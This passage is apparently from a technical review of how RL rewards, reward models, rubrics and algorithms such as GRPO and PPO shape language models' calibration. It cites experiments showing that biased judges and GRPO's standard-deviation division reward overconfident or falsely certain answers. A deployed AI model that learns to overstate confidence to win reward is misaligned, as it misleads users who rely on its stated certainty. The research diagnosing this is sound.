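| Model and answer style | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, direct | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama3-8B, chain of thought | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B, direct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
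| Mistral-7B, chain of thought | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Both repairs reduced calibration error in every row, and scores on general conversation tests stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. But the models remained badly calibrated. Average AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60 with the repairs, compared with 0.55 to 0.57 before PPO. Most of the improvement therefore came from the models stating lower confidence overall, and little came from recognizing wrong answers.

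The averages also don't support the paper's claim that ordinary PPO worsened calibration. Llama3-8B's ECE fell, largely because the model became more accurate. Calibration worsened when training prompts included a request for confidence and the biased reward model scored the stated confidence. This effect was much clearer in Llama3-8B than in Mistral-7B.

Applied to DPO, the PPO-M idea worked better. With chain of thought, Mistral-7B's average ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.18.

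Bani-Harouni and colleagues later used both repairs as baselines on TriviaQA:

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.35 | 0.59 | 63% |
| PPO-M | 0.33 | 0.53 | 57% |
| PPO-C | 0.36 | 0.54 | 53% |
| Clamped log score | 0.02 | 0.86 | 63% |

Overall, PPO-M and PPO-C did no better than the untrained model. The comparison favors the log score, because training with it used the correct answers to TriviaQA's training questions, while PPO-M and PPO-C use only preferences. Bani-Harouni and colleagues don't describe how they produced the two baselines, whose lower accuracies suggest a different starting model. Still, the baselines' low AUROC agrees with Leng and colleagues' own results, as expected from rewards that aren't strictly proper.

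### Hedging in newer reward models

People usually express doubt in words rather than on a scale from 0 to 10. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models by adding a short statement of uncertainty to the start of answers. Four of the models were recent and near the top of their field. They argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer.

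All five judges preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one dropped by an average of 22.6%. This error is more harmful than a mild preference for directness, because a model trained against such a judge can earn more reward by replacing a hedged right answer with a confident wrong one.

The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues computed the average difference between the reward models' internal activations on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, then removed that direction from the activations before each model computed its score. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. Afterward, each reward model scored direct answers higher on questions it would have ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on the others, so the activations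 still held useful information about uncertainty. Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model against the modified reward models, so the effect on the language model's calibration is unknown.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did train one, using one of those five reward models without the repair. They ran GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with four random seeds, and surprisingly, ordinary RLHF left its stated confidence where it had been. They then subtracted a penalty for each token to make responses shorter:

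| Measure | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 41% |

The largest length penalty was 8 points per 100 tokens, so a ten-token hedge added 0.8 points to the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as pressure shifting from one bias to another. Under a length penalty, the model drops its hedges, and the reward model scores the remaining text as more confident. This is plausible, but the change in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy, which has no obvious connection with hedging. The length penalty had no cap, so capping can't explain why this model became more confident.

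The experiment also shows that a biased judge doesn't always produce an overconfident model. The bias appears in artificial pairs that differ only in tone, but responses in training differ in many other ways that may affect the score more. Leng and colleagues' prompts made the model write a confidence number that was visible to the judge, so the bias could easily affect the score.

How a judge scores hedging also depends on its training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports on a reward model trained on pairs in which the chosen responses hedged more than the rejected ones. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The chosen responses were also longer, so hedging may not explain all of the change, but developers can evidently shift this preference by choosing different training pairs.

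### How a rubric scores a confident error

A rubric replaces a reward model's single overall score with a list of criteria. For example, in HealthBench, a public benchmark of health conversations, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation that add points for useful content and deduct them for harmful or false content. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the total can serve as a reward.

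Consider a simpler rubric for a user who asks what is causing a rash. The grader gives up to 6 points for useful advice, 2 for a clear answer and 2 for making no false claims. A response with good advice names eczema as the cause:

| How the response puts it | Points if true | Points if false |
|---|---|---|
| "It is certainly eczema" | 10 | 8 |
| "It is eczema" | 10 | 8 |
| "It may be eczema, but I'm not sure", if the grader excuses hedged errors | 8 | 8 |
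| The same hedge, if the grader counts hedged errors as false claims | 8 | 6 |

A false claim loses 2 points, whether or not it includes "certainly". Hedging also loses 2 points, even when the claim is true, because a hedge isn't a clear answer. If the claim has probability p of being true, stating it flatly earns 8 + 2p points on average, while hedging earns at most 8. To maximize its expected reward, the model should therefore never hedge, however unsure it is. This is equivalent to the correctness-only reward, with a hedge in place of "I don't know".

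The ten-point limit isn't what causes this. If the grader excuses hedged errors, a flat statement pays only when

p > 1 − (points for a clear answer) / (points lost for a false claim).

Cutting the clear-answer criterion from 2 points to half a point raises the threshold from 0% to 75% without changing the penalty for errors. But as with any single threshold, the reward still gives a model no incentive to sound less certain when it is 80% sure than when it is 99% sure.

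Proper scores behave differently, whether or not they have a limit. For a claim that turns out to be false:

| Confidence in the false claim | Rubric | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | −0.36 | −0.92 |
| 90% | −2 | −0.81 | −2.30 |
| 99% | −2 | −0.98 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | −2 | −1.00 | −6.91 |

Each increase in misplaced confidence costs more under both proper scores, but nothing more under the rubric.

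A designer could therefore keep the ten-point limit and still reward honest confidence. For example, the designer could have the model state a probability for its main claim and replace the 2 points for making no false claims with 2 × (1 − the squared gap between that probability and the outcome), where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. As with the rewards in the previous section, a deliberately false claim given with zero confidence would then earn both points, so the rubric would also need to give at least 2 points for a true claim. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that their log score could also use a language model's verdict on whether an answer is right. Both methods depend on a grader that can tell whether the model is right, which is often hard to get.

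Criteria that discourage hedging are useful when a grader excuses hedged errors, because a model could otherwise avoid penalties by hedging everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, counts words such as "possibly" and "might" and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each one beyond an allowance that grows with length. Five extra hedges therefore reduce the reward by about 39%. This discourages evasive captions but penalizes justified doubt just as heavily, because the count doesn't depend on whether the model has good reason to be unsure.

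Rubrics can instead reward a response for expressing uncertainty when it should. HealthBench does this in a group of conversations about responding under uncertainty. The criteria test whether hedging suits the situation as the physicians saw it, not whether the model is calibrated.

Current work on rubric training mostly addresses problems other than calibration. *RAR^2* (2026), which trains on HealthBench and two other benchmarks, has the grader judge each criterion several times, estimates the consistency of the verdicts, and drops unreliable criteria. It reports better benchmark results and closer agreement with experts. Repeated judging removes random errors, but a grader that always marked down hedged answers would look perfectly reliable by this measure. A limited search of papers up to November 2026 found no measurement of calibration before and after rubric training, so it is an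 open question whether these rewards make models overconfident in practice.

### A limited penalty and a biased grader

A flat penalty and a grader who likes confidence can lead to similar behavior, but the flat penalty only fails to discourage extra confidence in a false claim, while the grader rewards it.

Removing the limit doesn't remove the bonus. Suppose a grader applies a strictly proper score but adds 0.2 × q for a stated confidence of q. Under the Brier score, the best report becomes p + 0.1, up to a maximum of 1. Under the log score, it is the value of q that solves

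p − q + 0.2 × q(1 − q) = 0.

| True probability | Best report, Brier score plus bonus | Best report, log score plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 55% |
| 70% | 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 100% | 92% |
| 99% | 100% | 99.2% |

The model is overconfident under both the Brier score and the log score, but near certainty it exaggerates much less under the log score. It also never claims complete certainty under the log score, because no finite bonus can offset an infinite penalty. An unbounded penalty therefore reduces the overconfidence that a biased grader causes but doesn't eliminate it.

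Leng and colleagues compared the reward models' scores before any clipping or shaping and found that the models scored high-confidence responses higher, even when the responses were rejected ones. Clipping therefore cannot have created this bias, although it may change how strongly the bias affects training.

A designer can use the same kind of test to find out which fault a grader has. The designer takes answers known to be wrong and has the grader score each one several times, changing only the stated confidence. If the score rises with confidence, the grader is biased and needs different training data or instructions. If the score stays flat, the grader may be neutral, and the reward needs a term that depends on confidence. If the score falls, that is a good sign, but the grader must also give higher scores to justified confidence in right answers, or the model will learn to state low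 confidence in every answer.

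## How the training algorithm rescales and clips rewards

A strictly proper reward can still teach a model to overstate its confidence, because the training algorithm may change the reward before using it. It may clip rewards to a fixed range or rescale them within each group of responses. The rescaling in standard GRPO makes models severely overconfident even with a proper score, and leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation largely prevents this. Ratio clipping, which limits the size of an update and not the reward, seems to do little harm to the calibration of stated confidence.

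### Reward clipping in the Atari agents

Reward clipping became common with DeepMind's Atari agents, starting in 2013. Some games award a few points at a time and others award thousands, so a learning rate that suits one game may be far too large for another. DeepMind therefore counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1. This allowed the same settings to be used for all the games, but it removed the difference between large and small rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet worth 10 points counted as much as a ghost worth 200.

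The size of the penalties relative to the reward for a right answer strongly affects how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a designer deducts 2 points for an ordinary error and 20 for a dangerous one. The model should then answer ordinary questions when it is more than 67% sure and dangerous ones when it is more than 95% sure. Clipping the rewards to between −1 and 1 reduces both penalties to 1, so both thresholds fall to 50%. Scaling all the rewards down by the same factor would keep the original thresholds. The Brier score already fits the range, so this clipping doesn't affect it.

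### How GRPO rescales rewards

GRPO deals with the scale of rewards in a different way. From the reward of each response in a group, often of 4 to 16, it subtracts the group's mean reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant).

A positive advantage makes a response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

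Subtracting the mean doesn't change which response is best when a response's reward doesn't depend on the rest of the group. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that it only multiplies the expected advantage by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. In a group of four, every expected advantage shrinks by a quarter.

The effect of dividing by the standard deviation depends on the reward. With a correctness-only reward, it mainly changes how much each question counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation as √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the share of right answers in the group. In a group of eight, this is 0.50 if four answers are right and 0.33 if only one is, so the division doubles the advantages in the first case and triples them in the second. Right answers still have positive advantages, and wrong answers still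 have negative ones.

Forecasts are different because every response in the group faces the same outcome. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and three responses report 70%, 80% and 90%. With the Brier score as the reward, the advantages are:

| Report | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average | Event happens, divided | Event doesn't happen, divided | Average, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
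| 70% | −0.043 | 0.157 | −0.003 | −1.31 | 1.20 | −0.81 |
| 80% | 0.007 | 0.007 | **0.007** | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.037 | −0.163 | −0.003 | 1.11 | −1.25 | **0.64** |

Without dividing by the standard deviation, the honest report has the highest average. The event happens four times as often as not, but the 90% report loses more than four times as much when the event doesn't happen as it gains when the event does. The rewards also vary about four times as much when the event doesn't happen, with a standard deviation of 0.131 instead of 0.033. Dividing by these standard deviations makes the loss and the gain almost equal, so the 90% report has a much higher average than the honest report.

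The problem is clearest in a group of two responses. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The better response gets 1 and the worse one gets −1, however close the rewards were. This works like a contest with a single prize, which can reward exaggeration.

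The bias should be weaker when a model states its confidence in its own answers and those answers vary. A group that contains both right and wrong answers has one standard deviation, so the division shrinks rewards for both by the same factor. But if every response gives the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, and the bias returns in full. RLCR also leaves out the division.

### The bias in two experiments

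Bereket and Leskovec tested GRPO with and without the division, along with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and PPO. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group and doesn't divide. PPO subtracts its critic's prediction. The reward was the log score, and reports were limited to between 1% and 99%, so honest reporting was optimal for any true probability in that range.

The first experiment used a toy model that only chose one of 99 probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes". The second experiment used Qwen3-4B and real biological data. The model had to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, would strongly affect a particular cell trait. The test genes were not in the training data.

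| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic data | ECE, CRISPR data | AUROC, synthetic data | AUROC, CRISPR data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the synthetic data, standard GRPO learned to report 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category below it. If the true rates are evenly spread, we would expect this policy to have an ECE of 0.24, because the rates above 50% average 75%, which is 24 points below the reported 99%. Tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a report falls, so it was about the same for all four algorithms, at 75% on the synthetic data and 67% to 68% on the CRISPR data.

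The CRISPR comparison may overstate the overconfidence a careful developer would see. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the GRPO model at the same late point in training as the others, although its reward on validation data had begun to fall early. Stopping sooner would probably have left it less overconfident. But the two versions of GRPO differ only in the division, so the contrast between them is strong evidence that the division causes the overconfidence.

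### The distorted target

Ye and colleagues derived a formula for the forecast that the division favors. Let p be the true probability of an outcome, and let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards across the model's reports if that outcome occurs. Ignoring the tiny constant, the favored probability is

(p / σ) / (sum of p / σ over all outcomes).

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the rewards have a spread of 0.1 if it happens and 0.4 if it doesn't. Then p/σ is 0.8/0.1 = 8 if it happens and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 if it doesn't, so the favored forecast is 8/8.5, or about 94%. The three reports in the earlier table have spreads in nearly the same ratio, so they lead to the same target.

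The target also moves as the model changes. Let s₁(q) be the score for reporting q when the event happens and s₀(q) the score when it doesn't. Under any smooth proper score, honest reporting is optimal for every probability, which requires

q × s₁′(q) + (1 − q) × s₀′(q) = 0.

A small change in a report near q therefore changes the score q/(1 − q) times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. If the model's reports cluster around q, the spread of the scores is also q/(1 − q) times as large when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by the spread multiplies the true odds by q/(1 − q).

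Suppose an event has a true chance of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. When reports cluster around 80%, training favors a report with odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Once reports reach 94%, it favors 64 to 1, or 98.5%, and after that 256 to 1, or 99.6%. Reports for an event that is 60% likely drift the same way, but more slowly. The drift continues to the top of the scale, where the toy model ended up. Bereket and Leskovec found the same bias in calculations with the Brier score and expected it with other strictly proper scores, and this argument supports them. Choosing a different proper score, bounded or not, would therefore not solve the problem.

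The formula describes an infinitely large group whose members all have the same information. Ye and colleagues note that it gives the direction of the current update, not a fixed goal for all of training. At the start of training, when reports are spread evenly over the scale, the two spreads are equal and there is no bias.

With more than two outcomes, the division can make forecasts either more extreme or flatter, depending on how the model's reports vary. Ye and colleagues prove that it makes them more extreme if the likelier outcomes have smaller spreads. But if three outcomes have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, with spreads of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the favored forecast is 44%, 33% and 22%, which is flatter than the true distribution.

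### Training forecasters with and without the division

In practice, Ye and colleagues found that the division made forecasts too extreme. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, many of which had more than two possible outcomes. They used either the Brier score or the log score with its small floor, and trained with and without the division. On 3,188 test forecasts, the results were:

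| | Brier reward, divided | Brier reward, not divided | Log reward, divided | Log reward, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.763 | −0.673 | −0.779 | −0.687 |
| Log score | −2.005 | −1.515 | −2.127 | −1.542 |
| Invalid forecasts | 121 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

The Brier score here is the negative sum of the squared errors for all outcomes, so it ranges from −2 to 0. The untrained model scored −0.731, so training with the division made its forecasts worse under both rewards. Some of the gap between the Brier-reward runs comes from invalid forecasts, which received the worst possible score. Leaving them out reduces that gap from 0.09 to about 0.04 but barely changes the gap between the log-reward runs. The share of questions on which the model's top choice was right didn't differ significantly within either pair, and most of the damage was to calibration.

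Ye and colleagues trained their main model without the division, using forecasts made at several dates before each event was decided. On the Polymarket questions, its Brier score improved from −0.731 to −0.626 and its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. On FutureX, a separate forecasting benchmark, its Brier score rose from −0.612 to −0.528 and its accuracy from 51.3% to 57.9%. Training on one date per event improved the Polymarket Brier score less, to −0.668.

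The model also learned to search for news, so better evidence could explain part of the gain. Ye and colleagues tested this by giving the trained and untrained models identical sets of articles. The trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 higher. Replacing the untrained model's articles with those the trained model had found improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.02, whichever model read them. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

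*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same problem earlier in a 14-billion-parameter model trained with the Brier score. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme. These shares alone don't prove overconfidence, since some prediction-market questions are nearly settled. But the model also gave a probability of 1 while writing that it might be missing something.

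With the division removed, some responses switched between English and Chinese or broke off into gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for this when they scaled up to about 100,000 training questions. The resulting model had an ECE of 0.054 and a Brier score of −0.192, compared with 0.089 and −0.215 before training. Polymarket's prices were still better, at 0.043 and −0.151. The gibberish may have come more from that setup than from the missing division, because in Ye and colleagues' experiments the division either increased the number of invalid forecasts or made little difference.

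The division can also exaggerate trivial differences. If four reports all lie between 80% and 81%, their rewards are nearly equal, but dividing by their tiny standard deviation produces advantages as large as if the reports had ranged from 50% to 99%. For this reason, *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a Brier reward without the division.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

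Subtracting the mean is no longer harmless when one response affects another's reward. This matters for calibration when a designer wants a model's sampled answers, rather than a number it states, to match a set of probabilities. For example, if 60% of people answer "yes" to a survey question and 40% answer "no", the model should answer in the same proportions. Gao and colleagues analyze a reward equal to twice the target share of the chosen answer, minus the share of the other responses that gave the same answer. The average reward is highest when the model's proportions match the target, so it works like a Brier score for sampled answers.

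When two responses agree, both lose reward. Subtracting the mean cancels some of this shared loss, and in a group of two it cancels all of it. Only the reward for choosing the more popular answer is left. Gao and colleagues' formula gives the share of "yes" answers on which GRPO settles, even without dividing by the standard deviation:

| Group size | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
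| 4 | 80% |
| 8 | 73% |
| Very large | 70% |
| **Target** | 60% |

They confirmed this on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers people gave in different countries. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model with two responses per question. GRPO raised the squared error between the model's proportions and the human ones from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected version, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08.

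### Ratio clipping

PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of responses. After the first update, the model differs from the one that generated the responses, and further updates could change it too much. Ratio clipping limits this. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token in a well-rewarded response gets no further push upward once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its value when the response was generated, and a token in a poorly rewarded response gets no further push downward once its probability falls below 0.8 times that value.

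Clipping the probability ratio limits the size of a step but doesn't change which report has the highest expected reward. Gao and colleagues similarly note that their own predictions still hold with clipping. Once a model has settled, its probabilities stop changing, so the ratios stay at 1 and clipping has no effect.

Bereket and Leskovec tested clipping on the synthetic data by making ten updates per batch, with a limit of either 0.2 or 0.001. At 0.001, even a change of a tenth of a percent in a token's probability triggers the limit. The ECE values were:

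| Algorithm | One update, no clipping | Ten updates, limit 0.2 | Ten updates, limit 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

Clipping didn't cause or correct overconfidence. All four CRISPR models also used clipping, and three of them were well calibrated. However, Bereket and Leskovec varied the clipping limit only for the toy model, which chose a single token without reasoning first.

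### Clipping and the spread of answers

Ratio clipping can affect how varied a model's responses are. Researchers measure this variety with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and near zero when it almost always picks the same one. Entropy often falls sharply during training that rewards only correctness.

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) traced part of this fall in variety to the upper limit. A token with a probability of 90% can rise by a factor of at most 1.11, so it never reaches a limit of 1.2, while a token at 10% hits that limit at 12%. The upper limit reduces variety because it holds back rare tokens but not dominant ones. The lower limit keeps rare tokens from falling further, which preserves variety.

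To isolate this effect, Park and colleagues trained models with random rewards, which carry no information about which responses are better. With both limits at 0.2, entropy still fell. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with real rewards for mathematics, removing the upper limit left average accuracy about the same, at 38%, but raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) also found that the updates the upper limit blocks tend to be ones that would have increased entropy.

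Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that GRPO training on mathematics raised the average token probabilities in both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between the two. Rewarding high entropy weakened both changes, while penalizing it strengthened them. In separate runs, raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 prevented entropy from collapsing. Together, these results suggest that a higher upper limit would make token probabilities less overconfident, but Jin and colleagues didn't measure calibration in the runs with different limits. Clipping can't be the only cause of the fall in entropy, because entropy also fell when they removed clipping entirely. A correctness-only reward favors putting all of the probability on the most likely answer, with or without clipping.

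Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, likewise found that token probabilities rise toward 100% in both right and wrong responses. They blame clipping, partly because the lower limit stops training from pushing bad tokens down further. This explanation conflicts with experiments by Park and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, who varied the lower limit and found that a stricter one keeps entropy higher.

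None of these entropy experiments included a reward for stated confidence. Low entropy could still do some harm under a proper reward, because training can reinforce only the confidence reports a model tries.

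## What has been measured in trained models

Many researchers have found that models are overconfident after post-training, meaning all training after pretraining. To show that the reward causes this, they would have to compare models that differ only in the reward. Most studies instead compare a model before and after a whole training stage, which also changes the training data, the model's writing style and how long it reasons. None of the comparisons below varies only the limit on a reward, so they can't show directly what a limit does. They do show how overconfident trained models are, and a few help narrow down the cause.

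### Models trained on human feedback

The best-known evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and used the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's confidence. This confidence closely matched how often each option was right before post-training, but the match was much worse afterward.

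GPT-4's post-training combined a reward model fitted to human preferences, rewards from classifiers that applied written rules, and supervised examples. Any of these could have changed the probabilities. The test also did not measure the confidence GPT-4 expresses in words.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, measured stated confidence in five chat models trained with RLHF. They asked each model for an answer and a probability. For comparison, they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one as the model's own probability. The ECE values for two of the models were:

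| Model and test | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| ChatGPT, SciQ (science exams) | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| ChatGPT, TruthfulQA | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Apart from an exception with Claude 1, stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled answers in every row, often by a wide margin when the model had to list four guesses with a probability for each. When Claude 1 gave one guess, its stated confidence had a higher ECE on SciQ than its sampled answers did (0.27 against 0.22).

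On TriviaQA and SciQ, ChatGPT's stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally good at picking out the more reliable answers, so stated confidence was better there mainly because it was lower. In Kumaran's 2026 tests of newer models, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did.

Tian and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning encourages a model to concentrate its probability on the most preferred answer, which would make ten sampled answers agree too often. They also found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of probabilities in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, although the chat version had also had supervised fine-tuning. They could not test ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Claude before RLHF, so their results don't show whether RLHF made stated confidence better or worse calibrated.

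### A correctness-only reward, before and after

Damani and colleagues came closer to isolating a reward. They started from a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained it with GRPO and a correctness-only reward, with no supervised stage in between. Each cell shows the result before and after training:

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
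| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |

ECE improved on the kind of question used in training and worsened elsewhere. The improvement on HotpotQA came from higher accuracy and is not evidence that the model learned to judge its answers. The model's average stated confidence there was about 93% before training. If that had stayed the same, the higher accuracy would have cut ECE from 0.53 to 0.30. Confidence instead rose to nearly 100%, so ECE fell only to 0.37.

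The Brier score confirms that the model almost always stated confidence near 100%. A model that always states 100% confidence has a squared error of 0 on right answers and 1 on wrong ones, so its Brier score, which is the average squared error, and its ECE both equal its error rate. After training, all three were 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the six other datasets. Someone who planned to check every answer below 90% confidence would have checked almost nothing, although more than a third of the answers were wrong.

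The increase in ECE on unfamiliar questions may depend on how the model is asked for its confidence. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number, its ECE on the six other datasets was 0.39, about the same as the untrained model's 0.40. In that test, the correctness-only reward mostly left existing overconfidence in place, as it did in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

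### Decision tokens

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested token probabilities on tasks with single-token answers, such as "safe" or "unsafe". They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO using a correctness-only reward. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples from CommonsenseQA or from OpenAI's content moderation data. They also tested the models on two datasets they hadn't used in training, OpenBookQA (science questions) and XSTest (safe and unsafe prompts).

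The table gives accuracy and then ECE, averaged over the three model sizes. In the last column, they combined GRPO with an extra loss on the decision token:

| Test | Before | Supervised | GRPO | GRPO with extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75%, 0.23 | 76%, 0.07 | 80%, 0.19 | 78%, 0.13 |
| OpenBookQA | 86%, 0.12 | 87%, 0.05 | 91%, 0.08 | 93%, 0.03 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79%, 0.19 | 86%, 0.04 | 89%, 0.11 | 89%, 0.08 |
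| XSTest | 80%, 0.19 | 83%, 0.09 | 85%, 0.15 | 85%, 0.10 |

GRPO lowered ECE on all four tests, but again only because accuracy rose. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an average confidence of about 98% or 99% before training and 99% or 100% after it. The models were already overconfident before GRPO training. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from them at that stage, the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of the responses.

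They traced this to the written reasoning. In one experiment, they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that supported a different answer. The model switched to that answer at least 92% of the time, still giving it a probability close to 1. The decision token's probability therefore mostly measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer. Damani and colleagues gave the same explanation for the inflated token probabilities in their model.

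The two training methods are hard to compare because the supervised models answered directly, while the GRPO models reasoned first. The reasoning alone could explain much of the difference in calibration. One could separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training method by training a model with GRPO to answer directly, or by giving the supervised models reasoning to imitate.

Yaldiz and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning couldn't improve calibration because the untrained models produced almost no moderately confident responses to reinforce. That would hinder a reward that depended on confidence. But a correctness-only reward gives a right answer 1 point whether its token had a probability of 0.6 or 0.999, so it would not have favored calibrated responses even if the models had produced more varied ones.

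Their extra loss does depend on confidence. It pushes the decision token toward certainty after a right answer and toward an equal split among the options after a wrong one. This reduces overconfidence but doesn't make calibrated confidence optimal. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a choice between two options and can't tell which of its answers are wrong. The average target for its chosen option is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so even a perfectly trained model would be 15 points too confident.

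### Unanswerable questions

Some questions have no good answer because they leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. It measured abstention recall, the share of these questions on which a model declined to give a definite answer, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

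They report that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. That figure comes from the first two rows below, which compare reasoning models with the models they were built from. The other two rows compare successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model series whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage:

| Models compared | What changed | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|
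| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | Imitated reasoning from DeepSeek R1 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.66 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 | Imitated written reasoning | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.71 → 0.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B, before → after RL | Reinforcement learning for correctness | 0.74 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.51 |
| Tülu 3 70B, before → after RL | Reinforcement learning for correctness | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.66 |

The large drops followed supervised training on reasoning written by other models. A correctness-only reward may have shaped those models, but the tested models never received it. The Tülu comparison isolates reinforcement learning much better, and there recall fell by only one or two points. Kirichenko and colleagues call this a surprising degradation, which is strong wording for such a small change. That stage also barely changed accuracy, so it may have been too mild to reveal much.

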